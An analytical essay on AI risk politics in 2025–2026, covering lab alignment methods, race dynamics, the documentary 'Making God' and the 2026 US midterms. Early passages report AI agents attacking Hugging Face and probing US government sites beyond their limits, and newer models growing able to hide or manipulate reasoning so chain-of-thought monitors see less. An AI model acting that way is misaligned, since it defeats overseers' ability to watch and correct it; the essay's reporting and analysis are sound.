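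Pachocki describes two main methods of alignment and a weakness in each. Developers can reward a model when its actions fit a set of written principles. This often works well, but the model may not apply the principles in situations its training did not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face respected a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits. Developers can also build on examples of good behaviour in the text a model first learns from. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model learns to bend its good-sounding reasoning towards whatever completes the task.

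Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI checks the results by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says this check is getting weaker because newer models mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

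He also complicates the contrast between capabilities and safety. Training on human feedback made early assistants both more useful and better behaved, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only because labs had built models that reason in words. He considers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released three days before his essay, significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Yet his account of OpenAI's plans also illustrates the race that Axiotes describes. He says OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that greatly accelerating such research is the right choice for the field as a whole.

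Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. These are personal judgements, including the percentage, but both men knew the work well, and Hubinger had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing his employer.

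Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely. He and Hubinger don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can think a problem is solvable before it has a plan to solve it. Amodei also wanted AI development to slow down enough to get through this stage safely, which suggests he did not expect safety work to keep up if development continued at full speed.

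International cooperation has a more mixed record. The worry about it was reasonable in April 2025, two months after the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. In September 2026, however, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The two governments are talking again, and a hotline for reporting incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not slow either side down.

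### The labs' replies

Amodei rejects the idea that a leading lab must make the race worse. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to others through the market. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the field.

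Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks they don't make up for the racing. Whether he is right depends largely on how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

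Anthropic has at least accepted some delays for the sake of safety. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It has also let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. These steps are voluntary, and Anthropic could drop them if a rival pulled ahead.

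The labs' other reply is that a company that slows down alone hands the lead to somebody else. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. They said no single lab could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary.

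This reply is strongest as a reason for one American lab not to stop while the others continue, and weaker as an objection to a law that slows them all by six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few" means three, a six-week delay would use up almost half of a lab's lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China.

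Officials in Washington disagreed. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China would not. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced work to steal. This is plausible for companies that train on the outputs of American models, but an American slowdown would not hold back a Chinese lab that could make the next advance by itself.

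## 2025 and 2026: informing the public as a way to slow the race

Labs that cannot slow down alone need governments to slow them down together, but in 2025 the most important governments were unwilling. Axiotes's answer was to appeal directly to voters. His theory of impact for the film *Making God* (how it was supposed to change the world) was that it would create "an informed constituency" that could support responsible AI policies at critical moments in the next two to five years, which, counting from April 2025, means between 2027 and 2030.

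### The steps from a film to a law

Axiotes and Narouei's plan is to make a film for viewers who may know AI only as ChatGPT. The film would be good enough for a major festival, where it would attract a streaming service and through it reach millions of people. Those people would at least understand the risks better, and at most some of them would protest, write to a legislator or join a movement, and politicians would respond with regulation.

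The film is now the safest part of the plan. In April 2025 the pair asked for $293,046, mainly for three months of filming. By March 2026 they had raised or secured about $1.6 million and taken on Insight Films, a British production company, as co-producer, according to updates on the film's Manifund donation page, *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed*. In July Axiotes announced that the film was fully financed. In late November he wrote that they had submitted it to several major 2027 festivals and would finish it early in 2027, a little later than he had promised in July.

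Festival selection looks like the biggest obstacle, because Axiotes puts acceptance rates at major festivals at 1 to 3 per cent. In March 2026 he and Narouei named Sundance, Hot Docs, Sheffield DocFest and IDFA in Amsterdam as targets. If each of the four chose independently, an average film would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting into at least one at a 1 per cent acceptance rate, and about an 11 per cent chance at 3 per cent. Their film's odds are probably a good deal better because, unlike the average entry, it has $1.6 million behind it and an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. A streaming service can also buy a film that every festival has turned down.

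A sale is harder to predict. Insight's last two features both went to Netflix, but Axiotes said in November that he could not give an "honest number" for the chance of selling this one to a major service. Amazon, which owns one of the three services he named as likely buyers, is also a large investor in Anthropic, and the risks he listed in 2025 did not include a buyer with a stake in the race. *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) reports that Amazon's film studio shelved *Artificial*, a $40 million drama about OpenAI, before the distributor Neon brought it to New York. Studios shelve films for many reasons, and a drama that portrays Sam Altman as a schemer is legally riskier than a set of interviews.

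Other films also reached the public first. Michaël Trazzi, who had made a documentary about a Californian AI bill, warned on Manifund in 2025 that a forthcoming film involving Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, might overshadow *Making God*. That film, *The AI Doc*, came out in 2026 and was one of two AI documentaries at that year's Sundance festival, according to the Sundance Institute's *Beyond the Hype*. It includes interviews with the heads of leading labs, whom Axiotes had promised to put a spotlight on, including Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Harris told SHOOTonline that he hoped it would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI. A successful rival helps if the goal is to inform the public, but it also makes *Making God* less necessary and perhaps harder to sell.

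If a service buys the film, Axiotes expects 8 million viewers in a conservative scenario, 15 million in a moderate one and 25 million or more in an optimistic one. He also writes that success would leave "hundreds of millions" of subscribers better informed. This contradicts his scenarios, because most subscribers never watch any particular documentary.

He gives no estimate for the last step, from watching to acting. If half of the 8 million viewers live in the United States and one in a thousand of them writes to a member of the House of Representatives, that makes 4,000 letters, or about nine for each of the 435 districts. In the optimistic scenario, it is about 29 per district. An office might notice nine letters about one bill in the week of a vote, but it would hardly notice nine spread over a year. This step is the weakest part of the plan. Money and good producers can improve the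 odds of a festival place or a sale, but they have much less influence on what viewers do afterwards.

### What earlier films achieved

Axiotes names *An Inconvenient Truth*, *Blackfish* and *Seaspiracy* among his models. In a 2011 article, *The Al Gore Effect*, the economist Grant Jacobsen measured how the first, Al Gore's 2006 film on climate change, affected purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which fund cuts in emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases in American zip codes within ten miles of one where it was showing rose by 50 per cent relative to purchases in zip codes further away. Jacobsen found little evidence that the people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

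The psychologist Jessica Nolan had found a similar result in 2010 when she surveyed people before and after they saw the same film. Afterward, viewers knew more about global warming, were more concerned about it and were more willing to cut their own emissions. When she followed up with a group of students a month later, their willingness had not necessarily led to action.

Both studies suggest that a documentary can influence people but that the effect fades quickly. This is a difficulty for a plan that needs public support to last until a critical decision, which could come at any time over several years. A film with a short-lived effect would have to come out just before the decision to affect it, and film-makers who depend on festivals and buyers have little control over their release date.

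*Blackfish*, the 2013 film about captive killer whales at SeaWorld, is the most encouraging precedent. In 2016 SeaWorld stopped breeding the whales and California banned the practice. In 2018 the company and its former chief executive paid more than $5 million to settle charges that they had misled investors about the damage the film was doing to its business. The film wasn't the only cause of these changes, since other campaigners had been working on the issue for years, but few documentaries have had such a clear effect.

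The comparison with AI is not very close, though. Families could punish SeaWorld by going elsewhere on holiday, and viewers of *Seaspiracy*, which attacks the fishing industry, can stop eating fish. A viewer worried about superintelligence can cancel a chatbot subscription, but that will do little to a lab that also sells to large companies and raises billions from investors. The useful actions are mostly political, and they need organisations that can tell people what to ask for and when. *Making God* will probably achieve more if such organisations are ready to recruit its viewers.

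Axiotes said he would track viewing figures, press coverage, mentions in policy debates, opinion polls, and surveys of viewers before and after the film. The surveys could show whether viewers learned anything, but the polls could show little about the film's effect because AI incidents and job losses also change public opinion. Jacobsen's comparison would be hard to repeat for a film that becomes available in every home on the same day. The film-makers could instead invite a randomly chosen half of a group to watch, then ask everyone in the group six months later whether they had contacted a politician.

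### From AI risk to "people power"

In a joint update in March 2026, Axiotes and Narouei said the film had changed from a documentary about AI risk to one about "people power" and the public's right to understand what companies are building in its name. They objected that the most consequential technology in history was being developed "with almost no democratic accountability". They wanted to ask whether anyone would stop the race, and whether people who knew what was happening might demand something better.

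This adds a complaint about who decides to the older complaint about what might go wrong. Either problem could exist without the other. If researchers solved alignment next year, most of the worry about losing control would disappear, but a few executives would still be making choices that affect everybody. An elected government could run a reckless AI project with the full support of its voters. The remedies also differ. In 2023, Axiotes and Bolland proposed audits and approval for training runs, which put experts in charge of judging risk but would not by themselves give the public any more say.

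The new complaint has two advantages for a film-maker. It doesn't depend on a forecast, so a viewer who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away can accept it as readily as one who expects it in three. It also gives the film at least a recognisable story, about ordinary people trying to get a say over a handful of companies. In 2025 Trazzi had criticised the proposal for lacking an original narrative and for featuring many guests who had already made their arguments on podcasts and television.

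But a film that appeals to democracy has to accept what voters decide. They may want faster progress because they hope for new medicines or fear China more than AI. And the absence of strict laws doesn't prove that democracy has failed. British voters elected the ministers who preferred growth to regulation, and Scott Bessent, who said America could not pause, serves an elected president. A weaker but more convincing complaint is that governments made these choices before most voters had thought about the subject or any party had asked them about it.

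### Persuasion and honesty

Axiotes promised objectivity and said that the film's main goal was to understand whether people should be worried or optimistic, but he also hoped that viewers would protest. An honest investigator can hope for a particular result, but Axiotes had told donors what he thought of the labs before he had done most of the interviews, and his plan for the film's impact works only if viewers end up worried. By March 2026 the question had become whether anyone would stop the race, which assumes that someone should.

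The choice of guests will be a better guide than the promise. Gary Marcus disagrees with the people who expect AGI soon, so the film will contain some argument about how fast AI is advancing. It also needs someone who will defend the labs well. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, could outline that case. He wrote that he approved the grant because the platform is open to different viewpoints, and that he mostly thought the labs and chief executives such as Altman and Amodei were "generally doing good work". If *Making God* only ridicules that opinion, it will not have kept its promise.

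When Axiotes posted the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Caleb raised a related worry. He thought a good documentary could be very valuable and the team was unusually likely to get things done. But he also thought that a misleading film would do mild harm, and that it is easy to mislead. He was especially bothered by campaigners who blur the line between deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and global catastrophes. He thought some earlier campaigns by organisations where the film-makers had worked were "low integrity", citing work on deepfakes and hostile mobile billboards around the Bletchley summit. He said he didn't know whether Axiotes or Narouei had been involved in either.

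Axiotes answered that he and Narouei held different views from their former employers and communicated differently, although he still thought that Conjecture and Control AI, the campaign group where Narouei had been creative director, did good work on the whole. He said the film would treat the different harms separately. He thought people feel more threatened by losing their jobs than by the end of the world, so the film would explain the threat to jobs first and then show how the same AI might help terrorists make biological weapons.

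This is a sensible way to hold an audience's attention, and it need not be dishonest. But the step from jobs to weapons could mislead viewers even if every sentence in the film is true. Viewers who were convinced by the account of office work disappearing may carry that confidence over to the next claim, which rests on a different kind of evidence. A careful film would include how likely its experts think each outcome is and where they disagree. Caleb's condition was that campaigners can build broad coalitions and talk about smaller harms as long as they are open about what motivates them. Axiotes meets that condition in his public proposals, but few people who find the film on Netflix will have read them.

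### What the 2026 midterms showed

The American elections of November 2026 tested whether public concern can move AI policy. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim's judgement and the poll result can both be right, because someone who was always going to vote Democratic can truthfully tell a pollster that AI mattered a great deal.

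The effect was clearest where voters could decide directly. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, of which 40 went against the industry. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building one in their own community. These results support Axiotes's basic premise that a roused public can override a rich industry.

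Yet these voters were objecting to buildings near their homes, and many were worried about electricity bills. They got a policy that matched those worries. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Such bans might slow the race more than any safety law has so far, but they would not require anyone to test a dangerous model, and the labs could build elsewhere. So what people worry about matters as much as how strongly they worry. This supports making a film that explains the risks accurately rather than one that only makes people more alarmed.

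Public concern influenced Congress less directly. Hashim expects a strong law on frontier AI in early 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. His reasons include the size of the Democratic majorities and the failure of the industry's campaign groups, which will make legislators less afraid of them. The majorities would have changed the prospects for AI policy even if few voters had cared about AI. Money also mattered. By Gage's figures, campaign groups that favour safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, while the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. The larger sum is about 28 times what *Making God* had raised by March.

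President Trump would still have to sign any such law, and Hashim admits that nothing about Trump is certain. If Congress moves as fast as Hashim expects, it will vote around the time Axiotes and Narouei finish the film, probably before a streaming audience can see it. The film would then have to influence how officials enforce the law and whether Congress later weakens it, and it is harder to get the public to write letters about those issues.
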